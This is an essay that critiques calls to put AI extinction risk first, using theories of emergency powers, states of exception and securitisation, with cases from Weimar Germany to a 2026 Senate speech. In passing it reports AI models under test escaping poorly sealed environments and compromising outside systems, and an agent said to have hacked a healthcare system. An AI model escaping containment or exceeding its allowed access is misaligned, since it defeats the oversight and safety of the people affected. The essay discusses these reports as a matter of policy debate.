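# Emergency Framing and States of Exception: A Critique of Putting AI Extinction Risk First

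## The dispute over putting extinction risk first

Some of the people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity argue that governments should address that danger before AI's other problems. Their critics reply that this turns politics into an emergency, and that people in power have long used emergencies to suspend rights, escape accountability and postpone claims of fairness. Both sides put their case to a wide public in the spring of 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories called for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures at launch. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,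 two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the most advanced models. The climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe also signed.

The critics' best-known reply predates the statement by two months and responds to a different text. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly, as the extract in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) shows. Three days later Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper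 on the dangers of large language models, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In that reply, DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its emphasis. DAIR said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening: worker exploitation and mass data taking, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' outputs. It also wanted a say for the people AI systems already affect, including migrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering model outputs. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, put the complaint more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege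 that some of us don't have."

The critics were answering a call to halt, not the later statement on extinction risk, so the two sides were not quite debating each other. The later statement does not call for a halt, and its word "alongside" places extinction next to other dangers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments should "also" confront extinction risk while they grapple with misuse and misinformation.

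By late 2026 such warnings had spread well beyond the laboratories. In September 2025, ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state joined a call for international "red lines", according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A letter the following month called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, and was signed by both Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (BetaKit, *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*). In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By December Senator Bernie Sanders had called AI a "national emergency", though only the president can formally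 declare one (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Anthropic's chief executive had by then announced a halt to the development of its most advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

People can fear extinction from AI without ranking it first among AI's risks. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm other people. Scientists' public warnings about AI are not always about extinction either. In October 2026, around 400 scientists signed a letter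 asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### What "first" can mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a dystopia with no way out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since most of the AI debate is about extinction. The wider meaning works better for this dispute because it can cover harm done in the name of preventing extinction. If a world government seized total control to stop dangerous AI and never gave it back, the result may itself be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, though the narrow meaning would count it as a success.

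*Present harms* are injuries AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful denial of benefits and poor working conditions. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators who watch recordings of child abuse for a fraction of a Silicon Valley wage. The distinction between present harms and existential risk is not always clear. In 2026, AI models being tested escaped poorly sealed environments and compromised outside systems. Those break-ins are present harms, though they may also be signs of future dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, holds that they mostly reflect engineering failures and are little evidence of existential risk.

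*Existential-first priority* is the view that reducing existential risk from AI comes before other aims of AI policy. The word "before" leaves it unclear how a regulator with a hundred inspectors should divide them between existential risk and those other aims.

- **More resources.** Seventy inspectors work on extinction risk and thirty on discrimination and workplace surveillance. Extinction risk gets the larger share, but nobody's claim has to wait.
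- **Earlier action.** The legislature passes a law on the most advanced models this year and a law on benefits algorithms next year, perhaps because it thinks the first danger has a deadline. Now somebody does have to wait, and a good deal hangs on whether next year ever comes.
- **Lexical priority.** Any gain on the first aim, however small, outweighs any gain on the second. All hundred inspectors work on extinction risk for as long as the hundredth can lower it by any amount at all.

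Most advocates do not specify which of these they mean. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called reining in the AI labs, pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence "our top priority in Congress", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She added that it "can't wait until 2027", so she seems to mean timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a global halt, goes further. Its scientists write in *The Problem* (2024) that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would end in "an unprecedented catastrophe". In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) read that text as treating survival as the condition for any better future. This sounds lexical, though a person can believe that nothing good happens unless humanity survives and still refuse to give up a fair trial for a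 one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds.

The distinction matters because criticism that is devastating against the lexical version may barely touch a seventy–thirty split.

### The criticism in numbered premises

Critics seldom set their case out step by step. Assembled from the writings above and from older worries about emergency government, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advocates present AI extinction risk as an emergency.
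2. Doing so makes it acceptable to suspend or postpone rights, accountability and claims of fairness.
3. Those in charge tend to abuse such suspensions, the suspensions tend to last, and their costs tend to fall on people with little power.
4. Existential risk makes this worse, since its stakes have no ceiling, its end is unclear and few people can verify it.
5. Policymakers should therefore reject existential-first priority or constrain it.

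Premise 1 is about *emergency framing*, which means describing a danger as so grave and urgent that ordinary rules or claims must yield to it. Some advocates clearly do this. Hinton has given Congress "maybe a year" to act. Bengio thinks only about six months may remain to restrict the riskiest work, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity*, which notes that this is his own estimate, not an established deadline. Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as arguing that humanity must halt or strictly control the technology at once or lose everything. But they read only one text from each camp, and MIRI is among the more alarmed members of its camp. The 2023 statement contains no deadline and no call for exceptional measures. The premise is true of some advocates, and probably of more of them in 2026 than in 2023.

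The word "acceptable" in premise 2 is ambiguous. It might mean that emergency talk gets people to put up with a suspension, or that it would justify one. Critics need only the first meaning. O'Sullivan makes a claim of that kind when he writes that, with extinction at stake, public deliberation becomes "a luxury we cannot afford". The extreme case is what political theorists call a state of exception, in which a government suspends the ordinary legal order in the name of preserving it. Most of what worries AI critics is milder, such as a skipped consultation or a company that answers to nobody on the grounds that it is saving the world.

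At least some urgent appeals, however, call for more public control, and premise 2 has to allow for them. The 2023 pause letter says that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line DAIR quoted with approval. The 2025 superintelligence letter calls for a ban that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in", and it lists the loss of civil liberties among the dangers of the technology itself.

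Premise 3 is a generalisation about how governments behave once they have exceptional powers, not a claim about AI, and the historical record can support or undermine it. Because it describes only what governments tend to do, no single well-run emergency or tyranny can settle whether it is true.

Premise 4 applies the argument to AI and combines three claims. First, the stakes are so high that it is hard to name a measure that would be disproportionate. A court can ask whether closing a road during a flood was proportionate because a flood does limited damage, but here the survival of everyone, and of everyone who might ever live, is said to be at risk. Second, the emergency has no clear end. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous system does not recede as a flood does, and there is no set date for reaching "broad scientific consensus" on safety, the other condition for lifting the 2025 letter's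 ban. Third, the danger is hard to verify. Most citizens and judges cannot assess a forecast of superintelligence, and the specialists are little help to them. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton's and LeCun's assessments are so far apart that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises, even if all of them are granted. The premises are about emergency language and what it permits, while the conclusion is about how to rank aims. A government could spend most of its AI budget on extinction risk through ordinary statutes, with committee hearings and judicial review, and never mention an emergency. The critic must also argue that putting extinction risk first leads to emergency framing. That argument is plausible if putting it first means lexical priority, less plausible if it means acting on it earlier, and weak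 if it means giving it a larger share of the money.

A second gap is that the argument does not weigh the harms of a suspension against its benefits. Someone might accept an abusive, badly targeted and overlong suspension if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction. The critic must reply either that the reduction does not justify the harm or that the same protection is available without the suspension. This is one reason to keep "reject" and "constrain" apart in the last line. Rejecting the priority requires winning the argument over harms and benefits outright, while constraining it requires only that the limits themselves do not cause many deaths.

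### Two separate charges

The numbered argument merges two complaints that people often make together. The *suspension charge* is that emergency framing licenses the suspension of rights and accountability. The *sidelining charge* is that emergency framing pushes present harms, and the people who suffer them, out of view. O'Sullivan makes both. DAIR's reply is mostly about sidelining, but DAIR also complains that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. That shift is a way to escape accountability without any emergency law.

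The charges of suspending rights and sidelining people can each hold without the other. A government might fund its discrimination regulator generously and compensate people whom an algorithm wrongly cut off from benefits, while also letting a security agency read AI researchers' mail without a warrant because extinction is at stake. In another country, every right might stay in force and every court stay open, but the hearings, research grants and newspaper columns are all devoted to superintelligence, and warehouse workers cannot get a meeting.

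O'Sullivan's examples from government are of this second kind, complaints about emphasis. He objects that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but reserved its most forceful obligations for the largest models, and that Britain built a taskforce around extreme, hypothetical risks. Swoboda and colleagues dispute these complaints, partly by pointing to the order's provisions on bias, fraud and job displacement, and judge the claim that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms to be largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which ran the pause letter. Even if they are right, this would not answer the suspension charge, because none of the three arguments they examine is about emergency powers.

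Suspension and neglect also need different remedies. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, helps against suspension but does nothing for a moderator with post-traumatic stress. More money for labour inspectors would help the moderator but would not stop warrantless searches. A campaigner who tries to end the neglect of discrimination by declaring it an emergency too would make suspension worse.

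Both charges could hold even if the extinction risk is real. Many critics do think the risk is imaginary, or nearly so. DAIR, for example, called the risks "hypothetical" and the digital minds "imaginary". But that is a separate objection, since someone who sees no danger can reject the priority without mentioning emergency powers. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) list five complaints that critics raised against the statement and the pause letter: that the risks are speculative, that the warnings divert attention from real harms, that they are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, that they stand in the way of AI's benefits, and that they feed hype. Only the first is about whether the danger exists. Sætra and Danaher ask both camps to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of talking about it, and a critic of emergency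 framing can address only the politics.

O'Sullivan comes close to doing so. He clearly doubts the forecasts, but he says his proposals do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. They include proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research, which many people who fear extinction would support. A critic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can readily accept premises 2 to 4, because real wars and real epidemics have also served as excuses. But the more likely the catastrophe, the greater the danger of abandoning the priority altogether, and the stronger the case for keeping it under limits.

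## What counts as an emergency, an exception and a security threat

Emergency measures range from a mayor closing a road during a flood to the German government suspending free speech and assembly in February 1933 and never restoring them. Critics of emergency framing mostly fear measures like the German one, but calling something an emergency may lead to nothing worse than a closed road. A critic who shows that campaigners talk about an emergency has therefore not yet shown that anyone is suspending the law. The terms "emergency", "exception" and "security threat" are also easy to confuse, because they come from writers who were answering different questions and because English writers translate the German *Ausnahmezustand* as both "state of emergency" and "state of exception".

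### Emergency: urgency and scale

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, the political theorist Nomi Lazar doubts that anyone can define an emergency exactly. She compares it to a disease that doctors diagnose once enough symptoms appear together. The symptoms she names are urgency and scale.

A threat is urgent if it is too pressing for ordinary lawmaking, which takes years. An epidemic qualifies because it spreads exponentially while the legislature debates. A threat can also stay urgent for a long time, just as a cancer needs treatment until it is cured or in remission. Lazar adds that the longer a threat lasts, the more time the legislature has had to pass a considered law about it. She therefore thinks it sensible to put time limits on *emergency powers*, which are powers a government may use only after someone has lawfully declared an emergency. So a threat can stay urgent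 for a decade even if bypassing the legislature is justified only for the first year or two.

Scale is the range of people a threat is likely to affect. A heart attack is an emergency for the man who has it but not for the state, which would face one if, for example, a power failure shut all the hospitals. Lazar gives no threshold. She thinks everyone would call the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 an emergency, but she leaves open whether a snowstorm in Connecticut would qualify. In unclear cases, she wants institutions to lean towards caution.

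These criteria describe the situation but not the government's response. A country can get through an emergency using ordinary law, and a government can use emergency powers when nothing urgent is happening. States of emergency are also common. Lazar cites a United Nations list of more than 90 countries, including France, Britain, Canada and the United States, that had a formal or de facto state of emergency between 1985 and 1995, though most people living there would not have thought the legal order was suspended.

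### Schmitt's exception

For the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1922), an exception is much more drastic. It means unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire existing order. His *Political Theology*, written in the early years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt says outright that an emergency decree, a police measure or a state of siege is not necessarily an exception. During an exception, the state survives and keeps a kind of order, but law recedes.

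His argument starts from the fact that laws are general rules, written in advance for normal life. Nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency or what it will take to end it, so a constitution can at most specify who is to act, not what that person may do. Somebody has to decide whether the danger is extreme and how to remove it. Whoever can do that without answering to anyone is the sovereign, whatever his title under the constitution.

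Lars Vinx objects to this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. Lawmakers, he argues, can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on how a government deals with it without knowing whether the next one will be a plague or a coup. Vinx also notes that in many Western democracies nobody could in fact suspend the law altogether. These democracies may be badly prepared for a radical emergency, but they have a legal order, so a legal order can exist without a sovereign of Schmitt's kind. Schmitt concedes that time limits, mutual checks and a list of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less important, but he denies that they would eliminate it.

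Lazar objects to Schmitt on ethical grounds. If rules don't apply in an exception, nobody can break them, and politicians can do whatever they like. Some liberals accept Schmitt's picture of emergencies as exceptions and conclude that emergency powers are never justified. Lazar thinks this is self-defeating, because a state that collapses can't protect anyone's rights. She argues that rights still apply in an emergency. Governments restrict rights every day to keep order, for instance in the criminal courts, and have to justify it each time. An official who quarantines a street is restricting rights in the same way, only faster, and owes the residents the same kind of justification.

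The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, finds that in real emergencies governments usually alter the normal rules and produce huge quantities of new law, rather than acting without law. This counts against Schmitt's description, but it offers little reassurance, because a government can take rights away through properly issued regulations.

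Schmitt's history of dictatorship, published a year before *Political Theology*, is more useful for sorting real cases. It divides dictators by what they do to the constitution. A *commissarial* dictator, on the model of ancient Rome, temporarily suspends the constitution to save it. A *sovereign* dictator uses the crisis to abolish the constitution and create the conditions for a new one, claiming to act in the people's name. Vinx gives the governments of the French Revolution as Schmitt's example of a sovereign dictatorship.

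The distinction between the two kinds of dictator depends on how their rule ends, so it is hard to apply at the start, when both have troops in the streets and promise that normal life will resume. An observer has to look for other evidence, such as whether anyone else can end the dictatorship.

### Agamben: law in force but not applied

Schmitt insisted that the exception still belonged to the legal order in some way. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in *State of Exception*, describes it as a space empty of law, where legal rules remain valid but nobody applies them, and orders that are not laws carry the force of law. His extreme example is Nazi Germany, where Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, kept repeating that the Führer's words had the force of law.

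Agamben's historical model is the Roman *iustitium*, a "standstill" of the law that accompanied the Senate's declaration of a grave internal threat. It lifted restrictions on magistrates, above all the ban on putting a citizen to death without a judgment by the people. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed someone during the standstill could be tried afterwards. Agamben answers that the magistrate was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it. The *iustitium* did not create a dictator or any other new office. Agamben even denies that Hitler was technically a dictator, since the president had legally appointed him chancellor and the constitution was never repealed.

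Agamben's modern example of a state of exception is the military order that President George W. Bush issued in November 2001. The USA Patriot Act, passed the month before, allowed the attorney general to detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security, but the government had to charge or expel them within seven days. Bush's order allowed indefinite detention of non-citizens suspected of terrorism, and trial by military tribunal. Taliban fighters captured in Afghanistan had neither the status of prisoners of war nor that of people accused of a crime. Agamben argues that detainees under the order were outside every form of legal control.

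That was too strong as a prediction. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held, in *Rasul v. Bush*, that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court. Still, the example shows that a government can suspend the law for a few hundred men on a naval base while ordinary law continues to operate for its citizens, a possibility Schmitt's definition would leave out.

Agamben also makes a much larger claim, that the state of exception began as a provisional measure and became, during the twentieth century, a normal way of governing that nobody has to declare. His evidence includes the routine use of government decrees that parliament ratifies later. Generation Online's *The state of emergency*, another translation of the same lecture, uses the much milder term "state of emergency" for what has become the dominant form of government.

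The large claim covers too much. A decree on fuel prices that parliament approves a month later has little in common with indefinite detention, and a theory that groups them together doesn't help a reader decide which to worry about. The claim is also hard to disprove, because if an exception needs no declaration, the lack of one doesn't show that there is no exception. Critics of AI policy who borrow from Agamben would do better to use his description of people for whom the law has stopped working, because lawyers and journalists can check whether such people exist.

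### Securitisation: making something a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach scholars know as the Copenhagen School, set aside the question of whether a threat is real. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) they ask how an issue comes to be treated as one of security at all. Their answer is *securitisation*, which means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. It has four parts:

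- **A speaker**, usually someone with standing, such as a minister or a general, who says that the danger is existential.
- **A thing under threat** that has a claim to survive. This is often a state or a nation, but it could be a currency or a species.
- **An audience** that the speaker has to persuade. This might be the public, a parliament or a handful of officials.
- **An extraordinary measure** that breaks the rules people would otherwise insist on.

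Securitisation depends mainly on the audience. A minister who announces that the nation faces ruin has only made what the three authors call a securitising *move*. If the audience does not accept the claim, the issue stays in ordinary politics. For the authors, securitisation succeeds once enough people accept the claim to make emergency measures defensible, even if no one has yet broken a rule.

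Securitisation theory fits AI warnings less neatly than critics might expect. Eminent people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which names humanity as the thing under threat. But the statement asks for a "global priority", which means ranking the risk among other issues and requires no one to break a rule. The pause letter of the same spring asked for a specific measure, a moratorium, but a legislature could pass one in the usual way, after hearings, and opponents could challenge it in court. To count as a full securitising move, a warning would have to say that there is no time for hearings.

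Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also observed that speakers have had more lasting success warning of threats to limited groups, such as states and nations, than to humanity as a whole, because people rally more readily to "us" when there is a "them". The fear of nuclear war was a partial exception. AI may become another, but a warning on behalf of everybody does not automatically rally people as strongly as a warning about a hostile neighbour.

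The theory does not imply that the speaker is lying or wrong. The Copenhagen School generally prefers ordinary politics to security politics, but allows that securitisation is sometimes unavoidable, as when an army is crossing the border. To criticise someone for securitising AI, a critic therefore also has to argue that ordinary politics could have coped.

### Emergency politics beyond laws and states

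*Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a forum by seven political scientists (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi et al., 2021), offers the broadest of these notions. It defines *emergency politics* as a way of ruling in which people depart from convention and justify doing so as a necessary response to an exceptional and urgent threat. The definition requires both the departure, which is supposedly temporary, and the justification.

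The rule can be a law or an unwritten norm about how to reach decisions, and the rule-breaker can be a government or an international body. The forum discusses the World Health Organization during the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its main case is the euro crisis of the early 2010s, when European governments and institutions set up new bodies partly outside European Union law to get round the vetoes of certain member states. Nobody declared an exception or used military force, but the contributors Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White think Greece was in effect under emergency rule by Germany and its international creditors.

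Another contributor, Jens Steffek, points out that this idea of emergency is far from Schmitt's. Schmitt thought of an emergency as a fact, a struggle on the edge of civil war in which the state had to coerce its opponents, and he used the idea to defend executives. Kreuder-Sonnen and White, who use it to criticise executives, see an emergency as partly a way of talking, and the power at stake as the power to persuade.

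Kreuder-Sonnen and White reply that emergencies are never purely real or purely invented. A virus kills people whatever anybody calls it, but governments still choose whether to protect public health or the economy, and a government that pleads necessity is hiding that choice. This seems right, and it lets people in the AI dispute move past the question of who is exaggerating. Someone can believe that an AI system may escape control and still ask why the government chose a secret committee over a public inspectorate.

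Kreuder-Sonnen and White also describe emergency politics "from below". In the spring of 2020, the British, American and Dutch governments considered policies intended mainly to limit economic disruption, while their publics demanded urgent action to protect health and ordinary workers. People who sign letters about AI extinction look more like those publics than like Schmitt's sovereign, because they are trying to push reluctant governments and companies to act. A government that does act may still use the pressure for its own purposes.

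### Four cases

The table shows how each notion applies to a flood, Weimar Germany, the Covid-19 pandemic and a company that stops training its AI models. Weimar has two rows because the notions apply differently to the constitutional text and to its use in 1933.

| Case | Urgent and large-scale? | State of exception? | Securitisation? | Emergency politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana flood declaration, 2005 | Yes | No | Barely | No |
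| Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, as written | Depends on the occasion | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| The decree of 28 February 1933 | On a pretext | Yes, in Agamben's sense | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's Covid-19 rules, 2020 | Yes | No | Partly | Disputed |
| A company pausing its own AI training | Possibly | No | Only if it demands more | Only if it breaks a norm |

President Bush declared an emergency for Louisiana on 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina struck and the levees protecting New Orleans failed. The danger was urgent and threatened a whole city. The declaration followed an existing statute, and its main effect was to release federal help. Nobody had to persuade the public that the rules no longer applied, because emergencies of this kind are common and the rules already provided for them.

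Article 48 of the Weimar constitution gave the president an emergency power that was limited on paper. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take "necessary measures" to restore them, including calling in the army. He could also temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and assembly. He had to inform parliament, which could demand that he revoke the measures.

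George Schwab recounts the jurists' dispute over the limits on the president's emergency powers in the introduction to his translation of *Political Theology*. Most jurists held that the president could override only the seven listed articles. Schmitt replied that different committees had drafted the two key sentences. In his view, the list limited only which basic rights the president could suspend, and he could take any other measures the danger required. Schmitt still classed this power as commissarial, meaning that the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it.

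On the night of 27 February 1933 someone set fire to the parliament building. The next day, at Hitler's urging, President Hindenburg signed a decree described as a defence against communist violence. It suspended exactly the seven articles on the list, so even the strict jurists could accept its choice of rights. But rights could be suspended only temporarily, and nobody ever revoked the decree. Agamben concludes that the Third Reich was, in legal terms, a state of exception that lasted twelve years.

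His notion fits this better than Schmitt's. The Nazis did not suspend the whole legal order, and courts went on enforcing contracts and leases for people the regime had no quarrel with. The constitution formally remained in force while a second, unofficial structure of power developed alongside it. The comparison also shows that the text of an emergency power reveals little about whether it will turn into an exception, since the wording of Article 48 was the same on 27 February as on 28 February. Its safeguard was parliament's ability to say no, and within a month the government had arrested many of the opposition members and bullied most of the rest into giving up their powers.

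**Germany in 2020**

Astrid Séville, who also contributed to the forum by Heupel and colleagues, argues that nothing in recent Western politics resembles Schmitt's exception, because no crisis suspended all legal norms or revealed a sovereign beyond the law. She would call these events only crises, though she accepts that the stronger term may fit countries that are not settled democracies, such as Egypt.

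Séville uses Covid-19 as her test case because it was the best candidate in decades for a real exception. German regional governments restricted movement and gatherings, sometimes by ministerial decree. But they acted under the Infection Protection Act, which parliament had passed before the pandemic, and within the limits of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Citizens challenged the restrictions in court, and judges sometimes ruled against the government. Writing in April 2021, she finds that the authorities generally kept to the principle of proportionality, which requires that a restriction be no heavier than its purpose justifies. It also helped that power was spread across regional governments run by different parties.

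Her case is convincing against the claim that the lockdowns were a state of exception, but less convincing as proof that nothing was wrong with them. For the first eight months the restrictions rested largely on a broadly worded clause of the act, and parliament did not add a list of permitted measures until November 2020. Kreuder-Sonnen and White agree that Germany mainly followed steps laid down in advance, but they also say that it suspended individual rights and democratic procedures in the process. A restriction can be lawful, reviewable and temporary and still be too harsh. Critics who insist on the word "exception" make this harder to argue, because they base their complaint on a claim refuted by the fact that people could still challenge the restrictions in court.

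Séville thinks that politicians who keep calling a crisis exceptional encourage a longing for heroic, unconstrained leadership, and she wants public debate to treat crises as regular events. Her advice applies both to campaigners who say AI leaves no time for procedure and to critics who see a state of exception in every strict AI rule.

If an AI company decides to stop training its most advanced models, it neither needs nor uses emergency powers. It may have stopped because it sees an urgent danger to a great many people, but it suspends nobody's rights, and every law that applied to it before still applies. Customers and shareholders may be furious, but legally the decision is no different from a carmaker's decision to stop a production line.

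The chief executive would be making a securitising move if they told the government that every rival must stop tonight, with no hearing or appeal, because human survival depended on it. Whether the move succeeded would depend on the government's response. Pausing and asking for ordinary legislation would not count as securitisation.

Emergency politics is the hardest notion to apply here. The forum extends it beyond states, but only to bodies that exercise authority over others, such as the Security Council. A private firm deciding what to do with its own computers doesn't exercise that kind of authority. The notion fits better if the firm breaks a norm that outsiders rely on. Suppose a company had promised to let independent evaluators test each model before release, and then shut them out because a competitor was close and the future was at stake. The company might not have broken any law,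 but it would have used an emergency to escape a check on its conduct. A critic worried about emergency reasoning in AI firms should probably look harder at decisions to press on, like this one, than at decisions to stop.

### From emergency language to a state of exception

A critic who wants to claim that warnings about AI extinction have led to a state of exception has to establish four things.

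1. People with power accepted the warning. A senator's speech or a letter with famous signatures shows only that someone tried to persuade them.
2. A government then set aside a rule that would have bound it. A strict new law, passed in the usual way, does not meet this condition even if the speeches in its favour were hysterical.
3. The departure escaped legal limits. Either no earlier law authorised it, or the courts and legislators who should have policed the limits could no longer do so.
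4. The warning helped to bring this about. Governments sometimes want a power for years and use whatever alarm is at hand.

An agency might read AI researchers' mail to look for dangerous projects. If parliament debates and passes a law allowing this with a judge's warrant, it is ordinary surveillance law, wise or not. If the government declares an emergency under an existing statute and the agency may read mail for thirty days, subject to review in court, it is using an emergency power. If the law against opening mail stays on the books, but the agency opens it anyway and judges decline to hear complaints because human survival is at stake, this is what Agamben describes, at least for the researchers concerned. It would still fall far short of Schmitt's exception, because the law would work normally for everyone else.

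Critics can also make a smaller accusation, such as that a ministry cited the urgency of AI risk as its reason for skipping a public consultation it had always held before. This would count as emergency politics in the forum's sense, even without secret police or an attack on parliament, and a critic could prove it from the ministry's calendar.

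## Whether AI extinction risk is an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was "a national emergency". He wanted a pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The first two demands come from a bill he had announced in September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

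Sanders based his case on threats to jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy as well as on extinction. He listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a multi-day outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. Citing the Australian prime minister, he also said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that such incidents could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". The reports of the speech give no evidence that AI caused the disruptions to air travel and banking. Mass unemployment and human extinction are also very different dangers, and a country could face an emergency over one but not the other.

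His comparisons were more modest than his headline. He said that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, and that a toy that injured children would cause an uproar. Health inspectors close restaurants under ordinary law, without anyone declaring an emergency.

The speech gave nobody new legal power, since only the president can declare a national emergency. A subheading in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* describes Sanders as calling on Donald Trump to act, but the words quoted below it are addressed to Congress. Sanders was asking for a statute, which Congress could debate, amend or reject. An earlier essay in the same magazine, *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, did ask for emergency powers, arguing that declaring a national emergency at once was reasonable and that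 the president could defensibly use his war powers to take "just enough control" of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that Sanders invoked no emergency powers but thinks his language could still do harm. If politicians raise false alarms now, it argues, people may not listen when a real AI emergency arrives, such as a widespread cyberattack. It also objects to making developers wait for government approval, because that would rule out the best outcomes of AI along with the worst. For example, AI already helps people respond to natural disasters and find cooling towers likely to harbour Legionnaires' disease. Cato adds that earlier alarms came to nothing, including those about the Y2K computer bug and public access to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that now looks basic.

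The GPT-2 alarm supports Cato's case better than the Y2K alarm does. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for most of 2019, then released it, and no disaster followed. Before Y2K, companies and governments spent years repairing their software, so the quiet New Year's Day of 2000 may mean either that the danger was small or that the repairs worked. Cato's argument about the harm of false alarms is stronger, since a public that has heard several may well ignore the next. But whether the alarm about AI extinction is false or the risk is a real emergency depends on how grave the danger is, how close it is, whether ordinary means can deal with it, and whether anyone could tell when it was over.

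### Gravity

Human extinction is as grave as a harm can be, so the only doubt is whether it is likely enough to be an emergency. Sanders relied on Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades. This is one eminent man's judgement, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check it against. Sanders himself acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026) reports.

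Some people reject the estimate outright. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the "technofascists" who control the software. If she is right, there may still be a political emergency, and giving the government more power over AI could make it worse.

A reader can reject Hinton's figure and still find the danger grave, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eighty million deaths. Gravity is the easiest test for AI extinction risk to pass, but a grave danger is not necessarily an emergency. A large enough asteroid could also kill everyone, but astronomers know of none that is about to hit, so governments pay them to keep looking and have not declared an emergency.

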